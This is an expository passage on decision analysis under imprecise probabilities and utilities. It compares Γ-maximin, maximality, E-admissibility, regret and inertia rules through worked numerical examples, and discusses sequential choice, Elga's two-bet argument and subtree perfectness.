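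A choice made by Γ-maximin or Γ-maximax also doesn't show how much the decision maker knows. In the example with f, g and h, Γ-maximin picks a sure payment of 0.4 both when p is between 0.25 and 0.75 and when p can be anything from 0 to 1. The analyst should therefore report which options are maximal or E-admissible alongside any such choice.

Γ-maximin also violates independence. It ranks the sure 0.4 above f and above g, but below a fair coin toss between them, which is worth 0.5 in each state. Under E-admissibility, by contrast, if two options both fail, every mixture of them fails too, because a mixture can't be worth more than the better of its parts.

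Testing whether a criterion avoids certain loss doesn't distinguish Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility. Schervish and colleagues consider several bets, each of which would be the only acceptable choice if the alternative were not to bet. They prove that these bets can't add up to a certain loss under any of the three criteria. Each bet has a positive expected utility under every prior, so their total does too, and it can't be negative in every state.

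### When maximality and E-admissibility agree

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. An option that isn't worse than the other under every prior-utility pair is at least as good under some pair, so it is best under that pair.

With more options, they agree if the decision maker can also choose any mixture of the options, there is one utility function, and the set of priors is convex and includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues attribute this result to Peter Walley. Under these conditions, if an option is never best, some mixture of the others beats it under every prior. When h pays 0.4, the mixture is a coin toss between f and g, worth 0.5. In Troffaes's example, a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 is worth 2.4 at every value of p, more than the 2.35 from option 5.

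Each condition matters. Suppose h has utility 0.6 and the set contains only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. No mixture of f and g has higher expected utility than h at both probabilities, because any mixture's two expected utilities add up to 1, while h's add up to 1.2. Option h therefore remains maximal even if mixtures are available, although it is not the best option at either probability.

The result can also fail when utilities vary. Suppose the probability p of state 1 and the utility u of the middle outcome can each take any value from 0 to 1, and three lotteries have these expected utilities:

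- X: pu/2 + 0.25
- Y: 0.4
- Z: pu/2 + (p + u)/4

Y is better than X when pu is below 0.3, and Z is better than X when p + u is above 1. If p + u is 1 or less, pu is at most 0.25, so at least one of Y and Z is always better than X. But no mixture of Y and Z is better than X under every pair, because a mixture must give Z a weight below 0.375 to beat X when p and u are both 0, and a weight above 0.58 when they are both 1. X is therefore maximal but not E-admissible, even though both sets are convex and mixtures are available. An analyst who works with a set of utilities can't assume that the two criteria will keep the same options.

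Levi doubts that mixtures are usually available. He argues that if every mixture were always an option, nobody could ever face a choice between just two things. A company can toss a coin to choose between machinery and overtime, but a manager may find it hard to defend a major investment decided that way. If the decision maker wouldn't accept a mixture, the analyst shouldn't use it to reject an option.

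### What pairwise comparisons miss

Maximality depends only on comparisons between two options at a time. Levi's main objection is that these comparisons leave out information that matters when there are three or more options. In his example, p can be anything from 0 to 1, and someone can bet on state 1, bet on state 2, or decline both and get 0.

Suppose that a winning bet pays 55 and a losing bet costs 45. Betting on state 1 has positive expected utility when p is above 0.45, and betting on state 2 does when p is below 0.55. So whatever p is, at least one bet is better than declining. If a winning bet instead pays 45 and a losing bet costs 55, declining is best when p is between 0.45 and 0.55.

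E-admissibility rejects declining at the better odds and keeps it at the worse odds. Maximality keeps all three options at both odds, because in every pair, each option is better than the other at some value of p. The pairwise results are the same at both odds, so an analyst who recorded only those results couldn't tell that declining is best at some value of p under the worse odds but never under the better odds.

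This extra sensitivity gives E-admissibility a kind of inconsistency. At the better odds, declining is acceptable against the bet on state 1 alone and against the bet on state 2 alone, but not when both bets are available. This never happens under maximality. Levi doesn't regard it as a fault. If only one bet is available, some values of p favour declining. Once both are available, none do, so the decision maker has a new reason to reject declining.

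Schervish and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons can lose information even when mixtures are available. They construct two convex sets of priors over three states that differ in a single boundary point. One option is best only at that point, where it ties with two others, so it is E-admissible only under the set that includes the point. Yet the same options are maximal under both sets. Levi's example matters more in practice, because few analysts could say whether one boundary point belongs in the set.

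### Bounds that depend on the anchors

Interval dominance, Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax compare an option's value under one pair of prior and utility function with another option's value under a different pair. When the two pairs have different utility functions, the comparison depends on how the analyst has scaled those functions.

Suppose option A is worth 0.6 and option B is worth 0.5 under one utility function, and 0.4 and 0.3 under another. A ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and B from 0.3 to 0.5, so the ranges overlap and interval dominance keeps both options. Adding 0.2 to every value of the second function changes no preference, but A is then worth 0.6 and B 0.5 under both functions, so the ranges no longer overlap and interval dominance rejects B. Maximality and E-admissibility reject B both before and after the change, because A is always better by 0.1 under each function.

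The rule that every utility function must give the same two outcomes the values 0 and 1 prevents the analyst from shifting one function alone. But the analyst still has to choose the two outcomes, and this choice can reverse a recommendation. In the medical example, suppose the probability of disease is exactly 0.25 and the value of treatment lies between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures use a sick patient left untreated as 0 and a healthy patient left untreated as 1. The analyst could equally well keep the same 0 and assign 1 to being treated, since the patient is sure that treatment is better than untreated disease. Every value is then divided by the old value of treatment:

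| Outcome with utility 1 | Treating | Not treating | Γ-maximin picks | Γ-maximax picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy and untreated | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 | not treating | treating |
| treated | 1 | 0.94 to 1.25 | treating | not treating |

The patient has expressed the same preferences in both rows. Treatment is the better option if it is worth more than 0.75 on the original scale and the worse option if it is worth less, whichever anchors the analyst uses.

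*Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models* finds the same problem in many widely used decision rules for models that add up scores on several attributes. If the decision maker's preferences are only partly specified, the way the analyst normalises the scores can change the recommendation, even though it adds no information about those preferences. Normalisation has no effect on the ranking once the preferences are fully specified.

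The problem doesn't arise if only the priors vary, because rescaling a single utility function changes every expected utility in the same way. With several utility functions, Γ-maximin in effect assumes that the gap between the two anchor outcomes matters equally under each function. The decision maker may have a reason to accept this assumption, but an analyst who can't find one should rely on maximality or E-admissibility. An analyst who reports ranges can easily check whether the conclusions depend on the anchors by repeating the calculation with another pair.

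### What overlap means

Suppose a report gives the probability of state 1 as 0.25 to 0.75 and leaves f and g unranked. It could describe a person whose judgement is unsettled, a person with a precise judgement that nobody has managed to measure, or a group whose members disagree. These cases don't all call for the same decision criterion, even though the numbers are identical.

Levi is mainly interested in people whose judgement is unsettled. He calls such judgement indeterminate, and reserves "imprecise" for the judgement of someone who is committed to an exact probability but can't identify it.

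Levi recommends E-admissibility for indeterminate judgements, comparing choosing an option with believing a proposition. Nobody should accept a proposition they have ruled out, and similarly nobody should accept an option if no probability they admit makes it best. This is a good argument when the person admits every probability in the range. If the person admits only the end points, the analyst should ask why before using E-admissibility to reject an option that would be best at a probability between them.

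Whether a judgement is unsettled or unmeasured affects which choices are permissible. In a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assign a precise probability to each colour, the first choice makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second only if they expect more than 30, so no single probability distribution supports both.

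*Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* argues that both choices can be rational if a set of probabilities represents genuinely indeterminate belief. Each bet is best under some admitted distribution, and the person hasn't committed to using the same distribution for both choices. Someone with a precise but unmeasured probability has made that commitment, so at least one of their choices must be a mistake. The paper adds that indeterminacy permits the usual pattern of choices but doesn't explain why people definitely prefer it.

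The idea of a precise but hidden probability is often attributed to I. J. Good, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of his remarks suggest he meant it as a calculating device rather than something in people's minds.

*Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) observes that E-admissibility and maximality both always keep the best option, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. If a precise judgement does exist, E-admissibility has a clear advantage because it gives this guarantee with a shorter list. Rios Insua makes a similar point about sets of priors and utilities together. An analyst who knew the correct pair would recommend an option that is best under it, so the final answer must be among the options that are best under at least one pair in the set. The guarantee fails if the bounds are too narrow to include the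 correct pair.

Knowing that an option can't be best is most useful when the analyst can keep asking questions. Suppose the hidden probability is either 0.25 or 0.75, and h pays 0.6. More questioning will reveal whether f or g is best, so the analyst can set h aside. But if the person has to choose immediately, the wrong bet's expected utility is 0.5 below the right one's, while h's is only 0.15 below in either case. Levi holds that a person with a precise but unidentified probability shouldn't choose an option that can't be best. That rule is too strict here, because h is a sensible way to limit the loss from not knowing which bet is right.

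A group whose members disagree has a stronger reason to use maximality. Suppose one member is certain that p is 0.25 and another is certain that it is 0.75. With h at 0.6, the first member ranks the options g, h, f and the second ranks them f, h, g. E-admissibility rejects h, the obvious compromise, because neither member ranks it first. Maximality keeps h because it rejects an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. This is the Pareto condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a reasonable requirement on group preferences.

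If h is worth just 0.4 to each member, it should stay only if the group is unwilling to choose between f and g by tossing a coin. The toss is worth 0.5 to each member, so both should prefer it to h. If they are willing to toss the coin, they should add it to the list of options, and maximality will then reject h. Otherwise, h remains a possible compromise.

Γ-maximin may also appeal to a group, because it protects the member who rates an option lowest. This aim is coherent when the members share a utility function and differ only in their probabilities. If their utility functions also differ, the group must agree on how to compare one member's gains with another's, and the anchors alone can't justify that comparison.

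The members can also try to form a joint view. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) proposes that George and Tony, who disagree about the probabilities, should retreat from their firm opinions, at least for the sake of argument, to a shared position that presupposes neither. If they come to regard both opinions and everything in between as permissible, their joint judgement is unsettled in Levi's sense and E-admissibility becomes appropriate. With h at 0.6, E-admissibility now keeps h, because the shared position includes probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 that neither person accepted at the start.

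## Choosing when several options survive

In the alarm example, the operator can reject slowing down but can't rank the other two options. After the alarm, the probability of a fault, p, is between 0.308 and 0.632. Continuing is worth 1 − p, and shutting down is worth w, which is between 0.5 and 0.7. The analyst should find out which judgement is preventing a ranking before applying a rule to choose between them, because one more answer may be enough to rank them.

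### Finding the judgement that matters

Rios Insua, Martin and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory*, propose doing this in three stages. The analyst discards the definitely bad options, identifies those that could share the top place with the current favourite, and then looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the ranking. The first two stages leave shutting down and continuing. The third works with the difference between them:

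EU(continuing) − EU(shutting down) = 1 − p − w

Continuing is better when p and w add up to less than 1. If the operator learned that p is above 0.5, shutting down would be better for every admitted w. Learning only w would help much less, because shutting down is better for every admitted p only if w exceeds 0.692, which is the top 4% of its range. Learning only one of the two could not settle the choice in favour of continuing, because that would need p below 0.3 or w below 0.368, and both are outside the admitted ranges. Learning about both could settle it, for example if p is below 0.45 and w is at most 0.55.

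The operator stated a range for the prior, not for p, so the analyst should express the threshold as a prior. A prior of 0.2 gives a posterior of exactly 0.5, so the analyst should ask whether, before the alarm, the operator would have put the chance of a fault above one in five.

The smallest change depends on the starting point and on how the analyst measures change. Ruggeri, Martín and Rios Insua (2003), in *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, measure a change in the prior by the largest change in the probability of any event, and a change in the utility function by the largest change in any one utility. Suppose the operator's best guesses are a prior of 0.2 and a w of 0.6, so that shutting down leads by 0.1. These changes would bring the two options level:

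| Input changed | New prior | New w | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| prior only | 0.143 | 0.6 | 0.057 |
| w only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.163 | 0.563 | 0.037 each |

An analyst who varied one input at a time would overestimate how firm the recommendation is. The last row treats a change of 0.01 in probability as equal to a change of 0.01 in utility. This is only a convention, but it does no harm here because both ranges extend 0.1 on either side of the best guess.

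People keep revising their inputs as they learn what their judgements imply. French and Rios Insua (1991) therefore consider sensitivity analysis useful because it directs attention to the inputs that determine the choice. Here, the operator would examine the prior first and then w.

### Asking more, collecting data or stopping

New data would work even better here than new questions about values, because a reading from a second, independent alarm settles the choice whether or not it sounds. The earlier calculation showed this for the case where it sounds. If it stays silent, the two readings cancel out and p returns to the prior range of 0.1 to 0.3, so continuing is worth at least 0.7 and shutting down at most 0.7. The operator should therefore take the second reading if it is cheap and the delay is acceptable.

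Without such data, the analyst has to ask more questions, which people may be unable to answer in the abstract. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), which deals with models that sort options into categories, acknowledges that methods often assume people will answer every question and never tire. When someone can't specify a boundary more precisely, it suggests showing them options that two candidate models classify differently. The analyst could likewise describe a machine with a 40% chance of a fault, which the operator should keep running if w is 0.55 and shut down if w is 0.65. An operator who would shut it down has put w at 0.6 or more.

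Salo and Hämäläinen use the maximum loss of value, also called maximum regret, to decide when to stop asking questions. This is the most by which another option could turn out better than the chosen one. It is 0.192 for shutting down and 0.332 for continuing, the two extremes of the difference in value between them. An operator who is ready to shut down therefore can't gain more than 0.192 from further questions, and should stop if asking them would lose more value than that. Even if asking them would lose less, it may not be worthwhile, since 0.192 is the worst case.

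Salo and Hämäläinen also show why the last questions are often poor value. In their model, options have scores on two attributes, and there is an option for every pair of scores whose squares add up to 1. The decision maker says that the first attribute matters at least as much as the second and puts an upper limit on the ratio of the weights. The analyst then picks the option with the highest possible value. If the true ratio is 2, the losses are:

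| Upper limit on the ratio | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| none | 0.079 |
| 6 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.007 |
| 2 (exact) | 0 |

A rough limit of 4 saves 0.061, and finding the exact ratio saves only another 0.018. In principle, the analyst should keep asking questions until the expected saving no longer justifies another. But calculating that saving requires probability distributions for the true ratio and for the errors in the answers, and Salo and Hämäläinen concede that specifying them would take inordinate effort. The maximum loss is a more practical test because it can be calculated without these distributions.

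The analyst should also question people about every option with equal care before applying any further rule. Suppose two pumps are both worth 0.6, but the analyst has studied one for a month and put its value between 0.55 and 0.65, and has studied the other for an hour and put its value between 0.4 and 0.8. A rule that compares worst cases will pick the first pump, and a rule that compares best cases will pick the second, only because the analyst spent longer on the first.

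### Rules for a choice that can't wait

Suppose the operator has to decide now, with the machine still running. Four rules give these results:

| Rule | Shutting down | Continuing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest lower expected utility | 0.5 | 0.368 | shutting down |
| smallest maximum regret | 0.192 | 0.332 | shutting down |
| highest midpoint of the range | 0.6 | 0.530 | shutting down |
| stay with the status quo unless another option is better under every pair | – | – | continuing |

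The first two rules compare figures from different utility functions, so their results could depend on the anchors. The analyst can check this by setting the utility of shutting down to 1 and keeping that of a fault during running at 0. The expected utility of continuing then ranges from 0.53 to 1.38, and the maximum regret is 0.38 for shutting down and 0.47 for continuing. Shutting down is still the best option under both rules.

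In simulations, rules based on central values tend to lose the least value on average. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest this result may be doubtful because the simulations built each interval by multiplying and dividing the true ratio by the same factor. This always put the true ratio in the middle of the interval, where it may not be in practice.

### Security

Levi first keeps only the E-admissible options, then compares them on security, meaning how bad an option could turn out to be. This can lead to a different choice than applying Γ-maximin to all the options. Among Troffaes's six bets on a coin, Γ-maximin selects option 5, which pays 2.35 for certain. Levi's procedure removes option 5 because it isn't E-admissible, then selects option 3, which has a lower bound of 2.28.

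The order makes little difference in that case, but it can matter a lot. Suppose the sure payment h in the earlier example with bets f and g is 0.49. Option h is never best, so Levi's order leaves f and g, each with a lower bound of 0.25. A decision maker who would toss a coin between f and g has a good reason to reject h. Otherwise, following Levi's order means giving up almost half the guaranteed value to avoid an option that falls just short of being best.

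Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, derive Γ-maximin for a person with several priors and one utility function. They start from preferences that hold under every prior and ask how the person might complete them. Under their main assumption, Caution, the person finds a certain option at least as good as an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every prior. This is demanding, because the person must find a sure 0.4 at least as good as an option worth 0.39 under one prior and 0.9 under all the others. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Γ-maximin is extreme when the set of priors represents hard evidence, and they describe alternatives in which the final choice uses a smaller set of priors than the one behind the initial preferences.

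### Smallest maximum regret

The regret rule protects against missing a much better option, not against a bad result. Its choice can therefore change when a new option appears, even if nobody picks the new one. Salo and Hämäläinen give an example with two attributes whose weights are completely unknown:

| Option | Scores | Lowest value | Maximum regret, A and B only | Maximum regret, all three |
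|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |

When only A and B are available, the regret rule picks A, but when C is added, it picks B. Γ-maximin picks A in both cases. Salo and Hämäläinen conclude that anyone who finds such reversals unacceptable should use maximum regret only to decide when to stop asking questions.

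The reversal isn't necessarily irrational, because adding C increases the possible regret from choosing A. But B is now never the best option, since A is better than B when the first attribute's weight is below 0.6, and C is better than B when it is above 0.5. If the analyst applies E-admissibility first, only A and C remain, and the regret rule selects A again. A group might still want B as a compromise, but it should watch for members who propose an option like C only to help B.

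### Staying with the status quo

Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, adds an inertia assumption to preferences that are incomplete because a person holds several priors. The person gives up the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that this prevents a series of inconsistent decisions. An operator who moved freely between unranked options could shut the machine down and then restart it. Neither step would violate a stated preference, but the restart would leave the operator 0.02 worse off under every pair than if the machine had kept running.

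The rule is also easy to apply and doesn't depend on the anchors, but its recommendation can change with what counts as the status quo. If the machine stops automatically whenever the alarm sounds, the rule recommends leaving it off, even though no probability or value has changed. The rule also doesn't determine which option to choose if several beat the status quo, as *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* points out. If the automatic stop put the machine into an emergency mode worth only 0.3, both restarting and a proper shutdown would be better than that mode under every pair, and the operator would need another rule to choose between them.

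People often follow something like this rule. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) presents a model in which a person picks the default more than half the time if no option is best on every relevant attribute. It cites experiments from 1997 in which people put off choosing when no option had a decisive advantage. But inertia is a good policy only when leaving things alone does little harm or is easy to reverse, and an operator whose machine may be faulty can't be sure of either.

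### Shortening the list

Sometimes the decision maker can examine only a few of the surviving options more closely. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* proposes two rules that keep at most k options, where the decision maker sets k in advance. Both work like a game against an opponent who wants to cause regret. In the minimax version, the decision maker first names an option on the shortlist, and the opponent answers with the left-out option that could beat it by the most. In the maximin version, the opponent first names a left-out option, and the decision maker answers with the shortlisted option that best limits the loss.

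One example has ten stocks and five economic scenarios with ranges for their probabilities. Maximality keeps six stocks. If the investor can study only three, the minimax version keeps stocks 1, 7 and 8. It builds the list around stock 8 and adds the two stocks that could beat stock 8 by the most, so no stock left out could beat stock 8 by more than 4.6. The maximin version keeps stocks 7, 8 and 9. For each stock left out, this list contains a substitute that the omitted stock could beat by at most 3.0. This second guarantee is more useful for a shortlist.

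In 500 random problems with 20 options each, six of them maximal, the maximin version's list of six contained only maximal options every time, while the minimax version's list did so in 44% of the problems. The maximin version is much harder to compute when k, the number of options listed, is large, but shortlists are usually short. If an analyst first removes the options that maximality rejects, neither version can list them.

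Another approach is to rank the surviving options by the size of the set of priors under which each is best, which Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin measure in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. In the alarm example with w fixed at 0.6, continuing is best for priors from 0.1 to 0.143, or 21% of the range. The same priors cover 28% of the range of posteriors. The share therefore depends on the scale, and ranking options by it in effect assumes a uniform distribution over a range that the operator left open. These shares are useful for describing the set, but they are weak grounds for a choice.

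### The complaint that the method leaves people undecided

People who commission an analysis usually want one answer and may feel that a method that ends with two options has failed, but a standard analysis can't help them either until someone supplies the missing judgements. Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox theory treats people with incomplete preferences as irrational and gives them no advice, although such preferences are common in ordinary life.

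If the analyst chooses a prior of 0.2 and a w of 0.6 for the operator, shutting down is better by 0.1. With a prior of 0.15 and a w of 0.55, continuing is better by about 0.04. The operator has ruled out neither pair, so a report based on either one would present the analyst's choice as the operator's judgement. This reply works best when the operator's views are unsettled. If the operator has precise views that nobody has measured, the complaint is fair, and the analyst should keep asking.

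The complaint is also right that somebody has to act. The machine keeps running while the operator hesitates, so in practice indecision means continuing. A critic could add that picking a secondary rule is as arbitrary as picking a prior. This is partly true, since no rule is best in every case and Salo and Hämäläinen find no conclusive guidance on which to use. They suggest comparing several rules side by side or agreeing on one before the questioning starts. Otherwise, group members may argue for whichever rule favours the option they already prefer.

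However, a secondary rule can only choose among the options that survive screening, while a made-up prior and utility function determine the whole ranking. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish between a choice that a person can convince others is right and one that others can't convince the person is wrong. The decision not to slow down is the first kind, because shutting down is better under every pair. Choosing to shut down because it has the smaller maximum regret is the second kind. The analyst should report the two separately, so that someone who disagrees with the regret rule can still rely on the screening.

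## Decisions made in stages

The operator in the alarm example chose after the alarm had sounded, but could have decided beforehand what to do if it sounded and what to do if it stayed silent. Such a plan assigns an action to every possible observation. Planning ahead and waiting for the data lead to the same actions when there is one prior, but may lead to different actions when there is a set of priors. Someone who then makes each choice as it comes can end up worse off than under another plan they could have followed, whatever the truth is.

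### Why one prior avoids the problem

Under a prior π, the expected utility of a plan δ is

V(δ; π) = Σ m(x) EU(δ(x) | x)

The sum runs over the possible observations. As before, m(x) is the probability of observation x under the prior, and EU(δ(x) | x) is the posterior expected utility of the action that the plan assigns to x. The choice of action for each observation affects only one term, so the best plan takes the best action after each observation. Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, notes that statisticians often call this result the main theorem of Bayesian decision theory. The theorem justifies looking only at the posterior, which saves work. With two actions and 16 possible observations, there are 65,536 plans, but the analyst only has to make 16 choices between two actions.

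With a set of priors, the lower expected utility of a plan is the smallest value of V across the set, where each calculation of V uses the same prior in every term of the sum. Someone who waits and then finds the worst case can use a different prior for each observation.

Suppose a pump has either a worn seal or a cracked valve, and an engineer puts the probability of a worn seal between 0.1 and 0.9. Repairing the right part is worth 1, repairing the wrong part is worth 0, and replacing both is worth 0.6. A scanner identifies the right part 80% of the time, whichever part is faulty. If the scanner indicates the seal, the probability of a worn seal is between 0.308 and 0.973. Under Γ-maximin, the engineer then replaces both parts, because the lowest expected value of repairing the seal is 0.308, which is less than 0.6. By symmetry, the engineer also replaces both parts if the scanner indicates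 the valve, so the engineer gets 0.6 either way and the scan doesn't change the decision.

But the plan of repairing whichever part the scanner names is worth 0.8 under every prior, because the scanner is right 80% of the time in both cases. The figure of 0.308 comes from a prior of 0.1 if the scanner names the seal and 0.9 if it names the valve, and neither prior makes both readings unreliable. Under the prior of 0.1, for example, the scanner has only a 0.308 probability of being right if it names the seal, but 0.973 if it names the valve.

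Augustin works with losses instead of utilities, so his rule is Γ-minimax, which picks the option with the smallest upper expected loss. His simplest counterexample uses the set of all priors. Updating doesn't narrow that set, so someone who waits for the data before choosing takes the same action whatever the data are, while the best plan made in advance usually depends on the data. He also proves that finding the best plan under Γ-minimax is equivalent to solving an ordinary worst-case problem in which each prior is treated as a state of the world. Such problems can't generally be split into a separate problem for each observation.

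This reopens an old argument among statisticians about whether a conclusion should depend on data that could have turned up but didn't. Augustin doesn't take a side, but the answer can change the best action only when the analysis uses a set of priors rather than a single one.

### When waiting is defensible

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* treats planning ahead as the benchmark because planning uses only the decision maker's own priors and statistical model. But waiting is usually easier to compute, and it leaves no plan that the decision maker might later be tempted to abandon. The paper therefore examines when waiting is just a more cautious version of planning and when it introduces beliefs that the decision maker has ruled out.

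Its main example is a policy whose average effect on study participants is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect on the target population may differ from this by up to 1. Approving the policy is worth its expected effect on the target population, and rejecting it is worth 0. The decision maker believes that the expected effect on the target population, averaged over the two cases, is 0. So if the expected effect is −t in the bad case, it is t in the good case, where t can be any number from 1 to 3.

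Suppose a report on the study identifies the right case 90% of the time. Approving the policy is worth −0.8t after a bad report, which is between −2.4 and −0.8, and it is worth between 0.8 and 2.4 after a good one. The two reports are equally likely, so the lower bounds average −0.8. But approving the policy regardless of the report is worth exactly 0 under every prior. The averages differ because the −0.8 combines t = 3 after a bad report with t = 1 after a good one. This amounts to using a prior with an expected effect of −0.8, and the decision maker has excluded every such prior.

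In this example, a decision maker who can respond to the report will approve after a good one and reject after a bad one under either approach. The approaches conflict only if the decision maker must choose the same action regardless of the report. Approval and rejection are then equally good under planning ahead, but the averaged lower bounds favour rejection.

The conflict disappears if the decision maker drops the belief that the overall effect is 0 and lets the effects in the good and bad cases vary separately. Before the report, approving regardless of what it says is then worth at least (−3 + 1)/2 = −1. After the report, the lower bounds are −2.6 and 0.6, which also average −1. Giacomini and Kitagawa's class has this structure, and *Partially Identified Ambiguity* recommends applying Γ-minimax after updating only when the set of priors has this structure. The paper also proves that,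 under this structure, more informative data are never worth less to someone who waits. Both results assume that every prior assigns the data the same probability, so they don't cover the engineer's pump.

### Paying not to hear a message

Without that structure, information can have negative value. Suppose a bet on a fair coin gains 1.1 units of utility on heads and loses 1 on tails. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so Γ-maximin accepts it. As in the earlier example of dilation, a friend is then about to report whether the coin matches event Y, whose probability y could be anything from 0 to 1. Either report will widen the probability of heads to the whole range from 0 to 1.

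After either report, the bet's lower expected utility is −1, so a decision-maker using Γ-maximin refuses it and gets 0. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 0.05 not to hear the report, even though they could ignore it.

If the person chooses a plan before the report, they have four to consider:

| Plan | Expected utility | Range |
|---|---|---|
| always bet | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| bet only after a match | 1.05y − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.55 |
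| bet only after a mismatch | 0.55 − 1.05y | −0.5 to 0.55 |
| never bet | 0 | 0 |

The Γ-maximin choice is now "always bet", so the person has no reason to pay. But once the friend reports, the Γ-maximin choice is to refuse the bet. The person can carry out the original plan only by ignoring the rule at that point, or by placing the bet before the friend speaks.

Maximality and E-admissibility reject only "never bet", because "always bet" is better by 0.05 for every value of y. Each of the other three plans is best for some value of y. "Always bet", for example, is best when y is between about 0.48 and 0.52. After the report, both criteria allow the person to take or decline the bet. They don't force anyone into the conflict that Γ-maximin creates, but they don't prevent it either, because someone can decline after a match and also after a mismatch, which amounts to the rejected plan, "never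 bet".

They also give no reason to pay to avoid the report if the person can rely on themselves to carry out a plan. Paying 0.02 and then betting is worth 0.03, while hearing the report and betting anyway is worth 0.05. A small payment may be sensible for a person who can't trust themselves to bet after hearing the report.

Waiting for the report is unsafe in the coin example because a single number, y, determines the probability of heads after each possible report. If those two probabilities could vary separately, the probability of heads would already range from 0 to 1 before the report. A Γ-maximin decision maker would then refuse the bet from the start, and hearing the report would do no harm.

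### Elga's two bets

A similar problem arises without any data at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who cares only about money and whose probability for a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The person knows that two offers will come one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

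With a probability of p for H, these are the expected gains:

| Bets accepted | Expected gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| both | 5 | $5 |
| neither | 0 | $0 |

Taken alone, each bet is better than nothing under some of the probabilities the person admits and worse under others, so maximality and E-admissibility allow the person to refuse either one. But refusing both gains nothing, while accepting both guarantees $5. Someone with a precise probability p would never refuse both, because A is worth taking when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4.

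Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. He doesn't think a rule for using sets can forbid refusing both bets and still leave people the freedom that sets are meant to give. For example, the person could use the midpoint of the range, 0.45, to value every bet. They would then accept B, but a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to them. It is hard to see how evidence too weak to support an exact probability could support an exact price.

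One reply is that the person should choose a plan before the first offer and keep to it. Every plan that isn't ruled out includes at least one bet, so someone who refuses A because they have chosen "B only" has to accept B when it comes. Elga objects by comparing two situations in which Sally is offered B, one where she has already refused A and one where she was never offered A. Accepting or refusing B has the same monetary consequences in both, and money is all she cares about, so Elga thinks rationality must allow her the same choices. If she loses nothing by breaking a plan, a rule against it seems to him no better than a rule against breaking mirrors. He acknowledges that some philosophers disagree because people who keep their plans do better in certain circumstances.

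Another reply lets the earlier choice affect the later one. In one version, refusing A removes every probability below 0.6, so the person accepts B. Elga answers that choosing a bet is not evidence about the weather. If it were, someone could become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket. A milder version leaves beliefs unchanged but permits refusing either bet but not both. Elga objects that Sally still faces different requirements in the two situations.

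Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets and so miss a certain $5. He saw no obligation to use the same probability distribution for separate choices, and thought that requiring it would make people's judgements too rigid over time. His reasoning doesn't help a client who wants to know why they missed the money.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend Γ-maximin. Under that rule, a person who considers each bet in isolation refuses both. A person who looks ahead sees that after accepting A they would accept B too, because a certain $5 is better than a worst case of −$5, and that after refusing A they would also refuse B and get nothing. They therefore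 accept A and then B.

Looking ahead also helps under maximality and E-admissibility. After accepting A, the person ends up with either "A only" or "both", and both plans are admissible. After refusing A, they may end up with "neither". Accepting A is therefore safe even for someone who can't commit to a plan. Elga is right that Sally has no special reason to accept B once she has refused A, since the guaranteed $5 is no longer available. Her mistake would be to refuse A without knowing whether she will accept B.

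Elga's argument is also weaker as a criticism of decision analysis than as a claim about perfect rationality. He allows that some theories of choice with imprecise probabilities may be advice for people who fall short of that ideal. The client could avoid refusing both bets by making up a precise probability, but they could also do so by considering the two offers together, which doesn't require them to claim knowledge they lack.

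### Working backwards through a decision tree

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. Analysts usually solve one by backward induction, which starts with the last choices and works back to the first. With precise probabilities and utilities, the analyst replaces each later choice with the expected utility of its best action. This works because the best action at that choice doesn't depend on the rest of the tree.

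Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, call this property subtree perfectness. In their example, someone can take scones or go on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If they plan to skip the scones and have ice cream, they should also choose ice cream when only cake and ice cream are on offer. Huntley and Troffaes find that almost no rule except maximising expected utility has this property in general. Even maximising expected utility can fail after an event with probability zero, because the choice planned there doesn't affect the value of the whole plan.

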